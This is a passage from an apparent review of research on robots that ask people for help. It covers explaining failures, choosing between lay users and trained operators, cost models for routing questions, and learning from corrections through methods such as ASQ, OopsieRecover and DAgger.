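A robot might be able to explain what went wrong without a replay, by saying, "I have trouble with glass mugs. Should I treat them like ceramic ones?" Peng and colleagues didn't compare their replays with a sentence like this, but a later study did something similar on a physical robot.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is about robots that have learned from incomplete demonstrations. Suppose someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, and pass close to a laptop in some demonstrations and far from it in others. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

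The researchers describe the chance that a person demonstrates a particular movement τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(β_1θ_1φ_1(τ) + β_2θ_2φ_2(τ) + …)

Each φ_i measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how consistently they pay attention to it. Because the formula multiplies β_i by θ_i, a person who doesn't care about the laptop produces the same kinds of demonstrations as a person who cares but isn't paying attention. The robot can't tell the two apart from more demonstrations of the same kind, so it has to ask.

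Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies. If the cup's tilt stays within a couple of degrees in every demonstration while its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 50 centimetres, the person was probably attending to the tilt and not to the laptop. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate people who attend to each feature and people who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The software then considers every possible set of neglected features, U, and chooses the one with the highest probability given the variances σ_1², σ_2² and so on:

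P(U | σ_1², σ_2², …) ∝ P(U) × P(σ_1² | U) × P(σ_2² | U) × …

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, so a language model first removes features that most people wouldn't care about, such as the distance from a fork. This also saves the user from pointless questions.

The robot then names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. It learns how to handle that feature from the new demonstrations and everything else from the old ones.

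Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each person gave three demonstrations of each of two tasks in each of three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot just asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug the way it had learned to. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was unsure about.

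| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The reward measures how well the robot's preferred movements match the task's goals, on a scale where the worst and best movements in the test set are 1 apart. The explanation improved the reward by about 2% of that range, while the new demonstrations in the other two conditions made the robot slightly worse. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not.

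Most of the improvement depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues trained the robot on the demonstrations from the explanation condition but weighted them equally, the reward fell by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because without one there is no way to tell what the person was attending to. This is reasonable, but the study is still stronger evidence for the explanation and weighting together than for the explanation alone.

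The explanations did change what people paid attention to. In the explanation condition, the great majority of participants reported emphasising the feature the robot named. After watching a rollout, they often emphasised the wrong one, even though the researchers had told them all four goals of the task and reminded them before each condition. Most people apparently can't tell what a robot has failed to learn just by watching it perform badly.

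Some participants still preferred the rollout because it gave them something concrete to correct. One said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". A robot that shows its planned movement and also names the feature it is unsure about might suit both groups, but the study didn't include that combination.

The robot's explanation was also correct every time, because the researchers chose the feature. A robot that named the wrong feature would direct the person's attention to it and then give the resulting demonstrations too much weight. The participants didn't have to decide whether a feature mattered, because they knew that all four did. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could name the feature and ask whether it matters before requesting a demonstration. This would add the relevance question from DFA and let an owner who didn't care about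 the laptop say so.

### Explaining a failure that needs fixing now

DFA and ASQ both use the person's help to change what the robot does later. Often, though, the robot is stuck and needs someone to fix the problem immediately. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied what a stuck robot should tell a person without technical training.

Participants watched animations of a simulated robot that tried to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being missing, hidden from view or too far away. Participants diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more in one of five conditions. One group still got no explanation. Another was told only what the robot had failed to do ("Robot could not find the object"), and a third was also told why ("because the object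 is hidden from view"). The other two groups each got one of these explanations along with the last step that had succeeded, such as scanning the objects on the table.

The researchers analysed the results of 70 people, after excluding ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. People who heard the cause improved more at identifying failures than those who heard nothing or heard only the failed action. Hearing both the cause and the last successful step worked best. It was especially useful for faults in the robot's hardware or software, which people couldn't see in the animation.

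Asking people to choose the right fix is a better test than asking them to name a cause they have just heard, but the evidence that explanations help them choose is weaker. People who heard the cause improved significantly more than those who got no explanation, but Das and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over hearing only the failed action. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), which compared explanations with and without the cause on a similar task, did find that advantage.

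Das and colleagues wrote these explanations by hand, then trained a small neural network to produce them from the robot's data. The network learned from 60 failures in a simulated kitchen and gave exactly the right explanation about 82% of the time in a simulated office. In a second study with 41 people, its explanations worked about as well as the handwritten ones. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the same office failures that participants later saw, so it would probably do worse in a new building.

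The network's mistakes could also lead people to fix the wrong problem. It had trouble telling whether an object was too far away or too close to other objects. An owner who believed the wrong explanation might push the mug closer to the robot when they should have moved the nearby plates away from it.

### Fixing failures beside a real robot

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested similar explanations on people who had to fix the failures themselves. Fifty-five people who had never worked physically with robots helped a two-armed Baxter robot fill a shelf. Over four rounds, the robot handled 16 objects and failed by design on nine of them. Some didn't fit its gripper, some were too heavy, and some belonged on a lower shelf it couldn't reach.

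After each failure, the robot shook its head, explained the problem, and then asked for help. A low-level explanation included only what the robot couldn't do, a medium-level one added the cause, and a high-level one also added the last successful step. The table shows how often people fixed each problem in the first round.

| Explanation | Object didn't fit the gripper | Object was too heavy | Shelf was out of reach |
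|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| High | 100% | 97% | 61% |

When an object didn't fit the gripper, people could see the problem and handed the object to the robot, so more explanation couldn't help. People had more trouble helping when the robot couldn't place an object on the lower shelf. The researchers think people understood this failure but put the object on the upper shelf because they didn't know where it was supposed to go.

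The high-level explanation may have worked better because the request that came with it was more specific, rather than because it explained the failure better. In *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023), by Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, the robot's low-level request was "Place it for me", while the high-level version asked the person to put the object on "the shelf location that is out of my reach". More specific requests also improved results in Tellex and colleagues' experiments with furniture.

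The medium-level explanation helps separate the effect of giving the cause from the effect of making a specific request, because it gave the cause ("the destination is out of my arm's reach") but ended with a vague request. In the last two rounds, people who always got this version put between 36% and 45% of these objects in the right place, compared with 18% for those who always got the low-level version and 73% for those who always got the high-level version. This suggests that both the cause and the specific request helped, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 11 people.

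When objects were too heavy, the medium-level explanation worked worst in the first round. Of the people who heard it, 55% fixed the problem, compared with 82% of those who heard less. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can get in the way when it doesn't point to a solution. This may be true, but the gap is only six people versus nine, and the medium-level group fixed all of these failures in the last two rounds.

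Long explanations become tedious when the same failure keeps happening, so two other groups started with the full, high-level explanation and got shorter ones later. Khanna and colleagues conclude that these groups did about as well in the final rounds as people who always got the full explanation. However, the groups were small, and finding no significant difference between them doesn't show that the results were the same.

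They also report that one of these groups did worse in the last round, when the robot stopped explaining and only shook its head, but their table shows the group's success on the lower shelf rising from 18% to 45%. The table would match their description if the figures for the third and fourth rounds were swapped. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, developers have little evidence about how quickly a robot can shorten its explanations.

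Satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly between the three levels in the first round, even though most people who got the low-level version put objects on the wrong shelf. A manufacturer relying on customer ratings might therefore see no reason to replace "Place it for me" with something more helpful.

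## Lay users and trained operators compared

Even a well-worded question is useless if the person asked doesn't know the answer. The people a robot can ask fall roughly into two groups. Lay users own the robot or happen to be near it, and have no training in robotics. Trained operators supervise, correct or remotely control such robots, usually as a paid job. An available operator isn't always the better choice, because expertise covers several kinds of knowledge and operators don't have all of them.

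### Three kinds of knowledge

A helper may know what the user wants, how to do the task, or how this particular robot behaves. The mug robot can fail in ways that require each kind of knowledge.

| Failure | What the helper needs to know | Who probably knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brings the ceramic mug, but the user wanted the glass one | Which mug the user means | The owner |
| The gripper cracks a thin glass mug | How to hold thin glass | Most adults |
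| The robot crashes because it never saw a glass mug in training | How its policy reacts to unfamiliar materials | An operator |

Owners have trouble working out on their own why a robot crashed, whereas a trained operator may have seen the same control policy fail on other materials unfamiliar to the robot. The helper's location also matters, because an owner who is at work can't pick up a mug the robot dropped at home.

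A robot's question can supply some of the knowledge that a lay user lacks. In one task in the browser game by Ekpo and colleagues, people had to connect two robot parts. When requests used only made-up part names such as "Vornak", people succeeded 88.9% of the time if they could see labels on the parts and 7.3% of the time if they couldn't. When requests described what the parts looked like instead, the figures were 85.7% and 68.8%. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so the requests may have differed in other ways.

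The "experts" in this game were people whose screens showed more information, so the game doesn't measure the value of training. The overall success rates of 76.2% and 47.9% exaggerate the gap between the two groups, because the groups got different mixes of requests. On the 321 requests that went to both groups, the rates were 76.9% and 60.1%. The gap was similar, at 16 points, for requests written by three recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

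### Novices and experts in simulated tunnels

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 people with different levels of knowledge about robots. All were staff or PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11 knew something about AI and robotics but were new to the study's simulator. The other five were experts who had used it for one to five years.

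Each person watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels, where it met obstacles such as steep slopes and dead ends. The researchers had recorded its movements in advance, so everyone saw the same runs. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to, which ended the run. The researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next and measured how much of the tunnel it explored.

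Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediates and experts. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experts gave it time to recover. Experts also pointed the robot away from the trouble spot. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow passage where it was going to get stuck.

The robot explored significantly more after help from experts or intermediates than after help from novices or with no help. Help from novices made no significant difference compared with no help (p = 0.13). In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there was choosing a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. This happened near the end of the run, and few participants noticed.

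Novices were nonetheless as confident as experts, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. Intermediates averaged 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people gave ratings, but the result still suggests that a robot should not rely on an answer just because the person sounds sure.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to decide when to step in. This preference was strongest among novices, although the groups didn't differ significantly. All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and those two had no preference.

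Five experts are too few to show how experts in general behave. The limit of one intervention may also have put novices at a disadvantage. Someone who stepped in early couldn't help again if the robot got stuck later, and nobody could correct a badly placed waypoint. The statistical analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. It also appears to include only one unaided run per tunnel, which is too few for the lack of a significant difference to show that novices' help was worthless.

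### When the robot decides when to ask

If novices step in at the wrong time, the robot could tell them when to help. In a follow-up, Jiang and colleagues trained software to do this on records of 134 simulated exploration runs. It learned to ask when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and human help was likely to make a difference. They compared it with a fixed rule that raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or hadn't explored anything new in 10 seconds.

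Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check the objects the robot detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | n/a | 47% | 63% |
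| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants explored the most with the learned alerts, which also interrupted them less often than the fixed rule did. They didn't rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful, and they didn't trust the robot more.

The researchers compared novices with experts in a simulation, not in this experiment. They modeled how each group places waypoints, based on the 27 people in the earlier study. The table shows the average area the simulated robot explored.

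| | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Novice-type help | 190 m² | 217 m² |
| Expert-type help | 199 m² | 232 m² |

In the simulation, better timing added 27 to 33 square metres, while expert help added 9 to 15. Well-timed help from simulated novices beat poorly timed help from simulated experts. A developer might therefore get more from improving the robot's alerts than from hiring operators, at least for this task. But the simulated helpers all answered immediately, and the expert model relied on data from very few experts. The simulation also left out knowing when to wait, one of the experts' main advantages.

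### Correcting good and bad robots

How well people correct a robot also depends on how good the robot is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people from a university community each supervise 64 attempts by a robot arm to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards a different hole if they thought it was making a mistake. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

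| | Robot right 25% of the time | Robot right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct attempts that people "corrected" | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People held back needed corrections from the worse robot and gave the better one corrections it didn't need. They also stepped in earlier with the better robot, unless its movements disguised where it was going. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes, and to interfere too often with the worse one.

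Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and react to any sign of a mistake, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The participants had nothing else to do and believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded, so an owner who is cooking dinner would probably miss more mistakes.

The result matters for a robot that treats silence as approval. The rates in the table imply that about 26% of the attempts people left alone were failures for the worse robot, compared with 1% for the better one. Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7%, but those numbers are hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 26% is closer to the truth, a robot that often fails in a new home should ask whether it brought the right mug, even when nobody complains.

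The study had no group of trained operators. An operator who has watched the same robot for months may have a more accurate idea of its abilities but also stronger expectations.

### A serving robot with one button

Users can help a robot recover from a failure without diagnosing it. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers in a mock restaurant a tablet with a single button to press if something went wrong. GPT-4o, a language model, then used the order and the robot's recent actions to identify the mistake and choose the next action. For instance, if the robot had picked up the wrong drink, it could correct the mistake without an explanation from the customer.

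The robot completed 21 of 38 serving tasks (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Eight of those 43 tasks succeeded because of feedback. If they had failed, the robot would still have completed 35 of 50 (70%).

About half of the improvement therefore came from something other than the feedback. The second run had different participants, and its orders may have been easier to hear or its drinks easier to recognise. Chance could also explain the difference between 55% and 70%. A better experiment would randomly assign customers to tablets with or without a working button.

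The eight rescues are still good evidence that customers can catch mistakes the robot has missed, since they know what they ordered. But another seven tasks failed, apparently without anyone pressing the button. Terashima and colleagues report that some people didn't notice the failure, while others, especially children, noticed but didn't press the button. The customers were at an event and watching the robot closely, so people in an ordinary restaurant might catch fewer mistakes.

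Customers who had the button reported less anxiety about the robot than those without it (2.2 compared with 3.1 on a five-point scale). Most never pressed it, so having a way to correct the robot may be enough to reassure people. But the customers with the button also saw a robot that failed less often, which could explain their lower anxiety.

### The case for asking users

The best reason to ask users is that they know what they want. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports that a robot can learn what people want from their imprecise spoken or written corrections, even when some of them are new to robots. However, two people in the same house may want different things. A user may also want something unsafe, such as having the robot carry boiling water past a child.

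Users are also often close by, so they can pick up a dropped mug in seconds or tell the robot that the counter is wet. But they may not be watching the robot or free to help. A remote operator may be a better choice than a user who is busy, for example with changing a baby's nappy.

Lay users' help also has to be good enough to act on. The serving robot and the Spot experiment suggest that it can be if the robot asks for something simple at the right time. The evidence is less encouraging when users have to judge the cause of a failure or plan a way out of it. In the tunnel study, novices were confident even when their waypoints didn't help.

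To improve, the robot must also be able to learn from lay users, but there is little evidence on whether it can. *BlenDAgger* (2026) had 14 non-expert users correct a robot arm, but the researchers fine-tuned the policy on expert data, which saved time and kept the policy the same for all participants. The experiment therefore shows how lay users felt about giving corrections, but not whether a robot gets better by learning from them. The study of language corrections did use participants' own corrections on a real arm, but combined them with demonstrations that experts had collected.

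### The case for asking operators

Operators' main advantage is that they know how the robot behaves. The tunnel study supports this, since its experts were better at judging when the robot needed help and where to send it. But the intermediates did better than the novices even though they had never used the simulator. This suggests that some general knowledge of robots helps a lot, and that a short course might bring owners closer to the level of trained operators. Nobody has tested this on owners of home robots, who may have less time and interest than research staff.

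Operators should also give more reliable corrections, but training doesn't guarantee this. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports on eight people familiar with teleoperation who supervised simulated robots in training and tended to step in when the robot stalled. The researchers estimated that, depending on the person and the task, only 52% to 70% of the corrective actions were better than what the robot would have done at that moment. A series of actions can still rescue the robot even if some of them are poor, but the robot shouldn't treat every movement an operator makes as correct.

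An operator who helps many robots can recognise a problem that looks like a one-off to each owner. If glass mugs cause crashes in 20 kitchens, the operator can tell the engineers. *Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021) describes how an engineer could then update the robot remotely, or customer service could warn the owners of similar robots. But an operator with a mistaken idea about glass could repeat the mistake in all 20 kitchens.

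The argument for operators is strongest when a mistake could hurt someone. A company can train operators to recognise dangerous situations, test them regularly and give them clear rules about when to stop the robot. But none of the experiments above tested whether operators are better than owners at spotting hazards. An operator sees only what the robot's cameras show, while the owner may know that a toddler is behind the sofa or that the mug contains hot coffee.

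### When an operator is worth the extra cost

An operator's time usually costs more than a lay user's, so asking the operator is worthwhile only if the answer is enough better to justify the extra cost. Pathak and Krishna's cost model includes only one person to ask, but a second is easy to add. The values below are invented because nobody has measured them.

| | User | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking | 1 | 5 |
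| Right answer | 60% | 95% |
| Useless answer | 25% | 3% |
| Wrong answer | 15% | 2% |

Suppose the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time. As before, any repair costs 1 and the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after a useless answer, but a wrong repair now adds w. The chance of a wrong repair is therefore 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.30 after asking the user, and 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.038 after asking the operator. The average costs are:

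- acting without help: 1 + 0.6w
- asking the user: 1 + 1 + 0.30w = 2 + 0.30w
- asking the operator: 5 + 1 + 0.038w = 6 + 0.038w

Let w be the amount a wrong repair adds. The robot should act without help if w is less than about 3.3, ask the user if w is between about 3.3 and 15, and ask the operator if w is more than about 15 (4/0.262).

The robot could also ask the user first and ask the operator only if the user's answer is useless. This costs 3.25 + 0.16w on average, assuming the robot can recognise a useless answer. The table shows the average cost of each approach.

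| Added cost of a wrong repair (w) | Act alone | User | User, then operator if needed | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | **3.5** | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 8.0 | **6.4** | 6.8 |
| 50 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 11.2 | **7.9** |

Asking the user first works best when w is between about 9 and 23. When w is higher, the 15% chance that the user answers wrongly is too great a risk, because the robot acts on the wrong answer without contacting the operator.

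These thresholds depend heavily on how good the answers are. If a clearer question led the user to give a right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% and a wrong one 5%, the operator would be the better choice only if w exceeded 39. The kind of question matters even more. If the robot asks which mug the owner means, the owner might be right 95% of the time and the operator 60%. The owner would be both cheaper and more accurate, so no value of w would justify asking the operator.

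Designers also have to decide how bad each mistake is. *CATWAY* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary question, 5 to acting on an ambiguous instruction and 20 to acting on an unsafe one. With the invented accuracies above, a w of 5 would favour the user and a w of 20 would favour the operator over the user. When a mistake could cause harm that nobody can undo, the robot should wait for permission rather than rely on an average penalty.

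The choice of whom to ask also arises outside robotics. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) study how software can learn to choose among several experts by weighing each expert's accuracy against its cost.

Learning how accurate each expert is can take many queries, because the usual approach collects every expert's answer to every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method that achieves the same accuracy with less than 40% of the queries. That could still be too many for a household, since few owners would answer hundreds of test questions so their robot could rate them. A robot could start with average accuracy figures for owners and operators, then adjust them based on which repairs work.

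### Who should get which question

A robot can send questions about preferences to the user and questions about hazards to an operator, but it should split a question that involves both. If it asks the user "Should I treat glass mugs like ceramic ones?", the user might say yes, meaning only that a glass mug is acceptable, and the robot could then grip thin glass too hard. It should instead ask the user "Do you want this mug even though it's glass?" and ask the operator whether the planned grip is safe.

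The rule for hazards should also depend on whether the answer would stop the robot or let it continue. Anyone who sees danger, including a visitor or a child, should be able to stop the robot, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Only someone qualified should be able to let it continue, as with the collision safeguards on Fong's early robots.

Dividing people into lay users and trained operators leaves out many who could help. Honig and Oron-Gilad imagine an 85-year-old woman whose robot loses the ability to detect obstacles while carrying her belongings in a shopping mall. She could lead it by the hand, an engineer could run tests remotely, and a security guard could store it until a technician arrives. They also imagine the robot starting a fire, in which case bystanders who would normally help might refuse, and worried customers might overwhelm the call centre. A robot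 that relies on an operator to deal with hazards therefore needs a safe default, such as switching off its motors, for when nobody answers.

The closest test of such routing is *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*. The robot in this study collected medicines from shelves while two people solved Sudoku puzzles. One was in the room with an augmented-reality headset, and the other worked remotely through a screen. When the robot failed, the software calculated a score for each person:

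score = ability to handle this failure × (expected reward − share of the work so far)

Ability covers physical tasks, mental tasks and speed of response. The expected reward is higher for more urgent failures and for people who have fixed earlier failures more quickly. The software assigned the failure to the person with the higher score, then updated its estimate of their abilities.

With 20 participants working in pairs, this raised the share of failures fixed within the time limit from 69% under random assignment to 85%. It also cut the total time the robot spent waiting for repairs from 313 to 258 seconds and divided the work more evenly. The local person fixed at least 99% of their failures in time under both methods, while the remote person's share rose from 41% to 55%. Sending every failure to the local person might therefore have produced a higher success rate, but it would have interrupted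 the same person every time.

The study compares a local helper with a remote one rather than a lay user with an expert, because both people had the same short training. No published experiment seems to have sent preference questions to owners and hazard questions to professional operators, then compared that with asking only one of them. A system that did this would also need to assign work differently from this software, which sometimes gives a failure to the less capable person to balance the workload. That is reasonable for a misplaced medicine box but not for a robot holding a cracked glass near a child.

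## What the robot does with the answer

After the robot drops the glass mug, its owner might tell it, "You grabbed it too high." The robot can use this answer to finish the task by picking the mug up again, gripping it lower. It can also store the answer and look it up the next time it handles that mug. Or its developers can add the answer to the training data and retrain the policy, so that the robot reaches lower without looking anything up.

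The longer a robot keeps using an answer, the more the answer can help if it is right or do harm if it is wrong. If the owner is mistaken about the grip and the robot uses the answer only once, the mistake causes one more failed attempt. If the answer changes the policy, the mistake can affect every attempt until someone retrains the policy.

### Finishing the task with one sentence

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested how much a single written sentence can repair without retraining the policy. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated LIBERO tasks that neither had trained on. One annotator then sorted the instructions that had led to failures into four types.

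| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Asked for the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches for the right object, but its grasp is too shallow | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

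Their method can repair only execution misalignment. A person watches the failed attempt once and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a language model, turns this into a direction, a rough size and a time window, and the software adds a nudge to the policy's own movements:

a_t^corr = a_t + δ_t

Here a_t is the movement the policy chooses at time t, and δ_t is the nudge, which is zero outside the time window. "More" means 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The policy does everything else, so the nudge only has to bring the arm to a position from which the policy can finish alone. A person can't use a nudge to tell the robot to take the other bowl.

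In simulation, the corrections fixed 65 of 139 failures on tasks that π0.5 had trained on. On the new tasks they fixed 33 of 328, about half of the 64 failures that came from execution misalignment. Kwon and colleagues then moved the base of a real robot arm, which made the policy miss its grasps. With a familiar object, one sentence per run of ten trials raised success from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 of 30. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or without a correction, because the policy never got past the first step.

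The simulation didn't test whether the robot would have succeeded by simply trying again, so luck may explain some of the rescues. GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote the same kind of correction, but it rescued none of them in up to ten attempts. This suggests that lucky recoveries were rare, although bad corrections could also have spoiled attempts that would have worked. The researchers conclude that the person helps by judging how large the miss was and when it happened. A stronger model with a better prompt might be able to do some of that too.

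A robot should also ask for different help depending on which of the four types of failure it had. If it reached for the right mug and missed, it needs to know how far off it was. If it took the wrong mug, it needs a new target, and the answer has to go to a part of the system that chooses targets, such as the language model in KnowNo. The robot would first have to work out the type of failure, and VLA-TuG's results on new tasks suggest that this is hard.

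### Reusing a correction

A correction that rescues failed attempts can still do harm if the robot applies it every time. Kwon and colleagues express the change in the success rate as

gain = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

where p is the share of attempts that fail without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that it repairs, and β is the share of successes that it breaks. One of their tasks was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The robot failed in 9 of 50 attempts, and the correction repaired 5 of the 9. But it also broke 8 of the 41 successes, so applying it every time would have lowered the total from 41 to 38.

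The more often a robot already succeeds, the smaller the share of successes a correction can break before it does more harm than good. At this failure rate, a correction that fixes 5 of every 9 failures is worth applying every time only if it breaks fewer than about one in eight successes. A robot that stores advice such as "grab it lower" should therefore also store when the advice applies.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, describe a system that tries to work this out from the reason behind a correction. Suppose the robot is about to knock a mug against a coffee machine. A person takes over, steers the mug clear and explains the problem in a sentence. A vision-language model picks out the relevant things in the scene, such as the mug, the edge of the machine and the tray, and the software tracks each one in three dimensions. The model then writes a rule in the form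 of a cost:

C = C_gate × (C_correction + λ × C_task)

C_gate is 1 when the rule applies, for instance while the mug is close to the tray, and 0 otherwise. C_correction is high when the mug is too close to the machine. C_task favours movements that make progress on the task, and λ sets how much that progress counts.

One correction can have several explanations. The person may have moved the mug left to avoid the machine, or because they wanted the mug on that side of the tray. The software tests each proposed rule against the recordings. The robot's behaviour just before the takeover has to score worse under the rule than the person's correction, and the rule has to take effect before the takeover. If the rule fails either check, the model revises it.

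When the robot later works in a different kitchen, the model searches for the same kinds of object there. The policy, which never changes, generates several possible movements, the software predicts where each would lead, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest penalty.

Bahety and colleagues compared OopsieRecover with fine-tuning the policy on the same 5 to 8 corrections per task. In simulation, fine-tuning helped when the robot started from the situations in which people had corrected it, but not when the researchers moved the objects or changed the room. OopsieRecover did best in both harder tests. The researchers also had a real arm load a coffee pod, put a pastry in place and shelve an item. OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of the stages in these tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. When objects were in new positions in a familiar scene, its lead over the uncorrected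 policy was not statistically significant.

On a simulated coffee-mug task, OopsieRecover reached 84% success with eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28%. The paper is inconsistent about whether fine-tuning used the same number of corrections or three times as many, but fine-tuning did worse either way.

In another test, the researchers taught the system to avoid a steam handle with a single correction, then steered the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes. The rule prevented a collision every time. But because the robot was heading for a collision in all ten scenes, the test couldn't measure how often the rule would interfere when nothing was wrong, the kind of harm the microwave correction caused.

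The rules can describe positions and distances, but not contact force or properties the camera can't see, so a rule could cover "keep my mug away from the edge" but not "hold thin glass gently."

Facts and preferences can be simpler to store. If the owner says "my mug is the glass one", a robot that plans with a language model could keep the sentence as text and read it before choosing a mug. It would also need to store who said it, because "my mug" means a different mug when someone else in the household asks. A fact also needs a date, since "the blue mug is cracked" stops being true when someone replaces the mug.

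### Why corrections teach more than perfect demonstrations

Collecting more demonstrations of people doing the task well often improves the policy itself less than one would expect, because these people never get into the situations where the robot needs help.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a robot copying an expert will occasionally make a small mistake that puts it in a state the expert never visited. It has nothing to copy there, so it is likely to make another mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each one. If it recovered at once, it would average about 0.1 mistakes per attempt. If it never recovered, every step after the first slip would also be wrong, and the average would be about 5.

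In general, if J is the expected cost of doing the task, T is the number of steps and ε is the chance that the robot departs from the expert in a state that the expert visits, then

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The T² means that a task twice as long can go four times as badly. Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the robot trains on the demonstrations.
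2. The robot attempts the task with its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The robot adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains again.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

With DAgger the limit becomes, apart from a constant,

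J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε measures disagreement with the expert in the states the robot itself reached, and u is the most damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total damage grows with T instead of T². If the mistake smashes the mug, u can be as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger teaches a robot to recover, so it can't do much about irreversible mistakes.

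One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Training on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, which added one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller that copied it often got stuck up against obstacles, where the expert had never been.

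### How ThriftyDAgger sets its rate of requests

In DAgger, an expert has to label every state the robot reaches, even when the robot is doing fine. The expert can also find it hard to judge the right movement without holding the controls. Later versions instead let a person watching the robot take over. In ThriftyDAgger, by Brown and Goldberg's group, the robot decides when to call for help, and the person chooses how often it calls.

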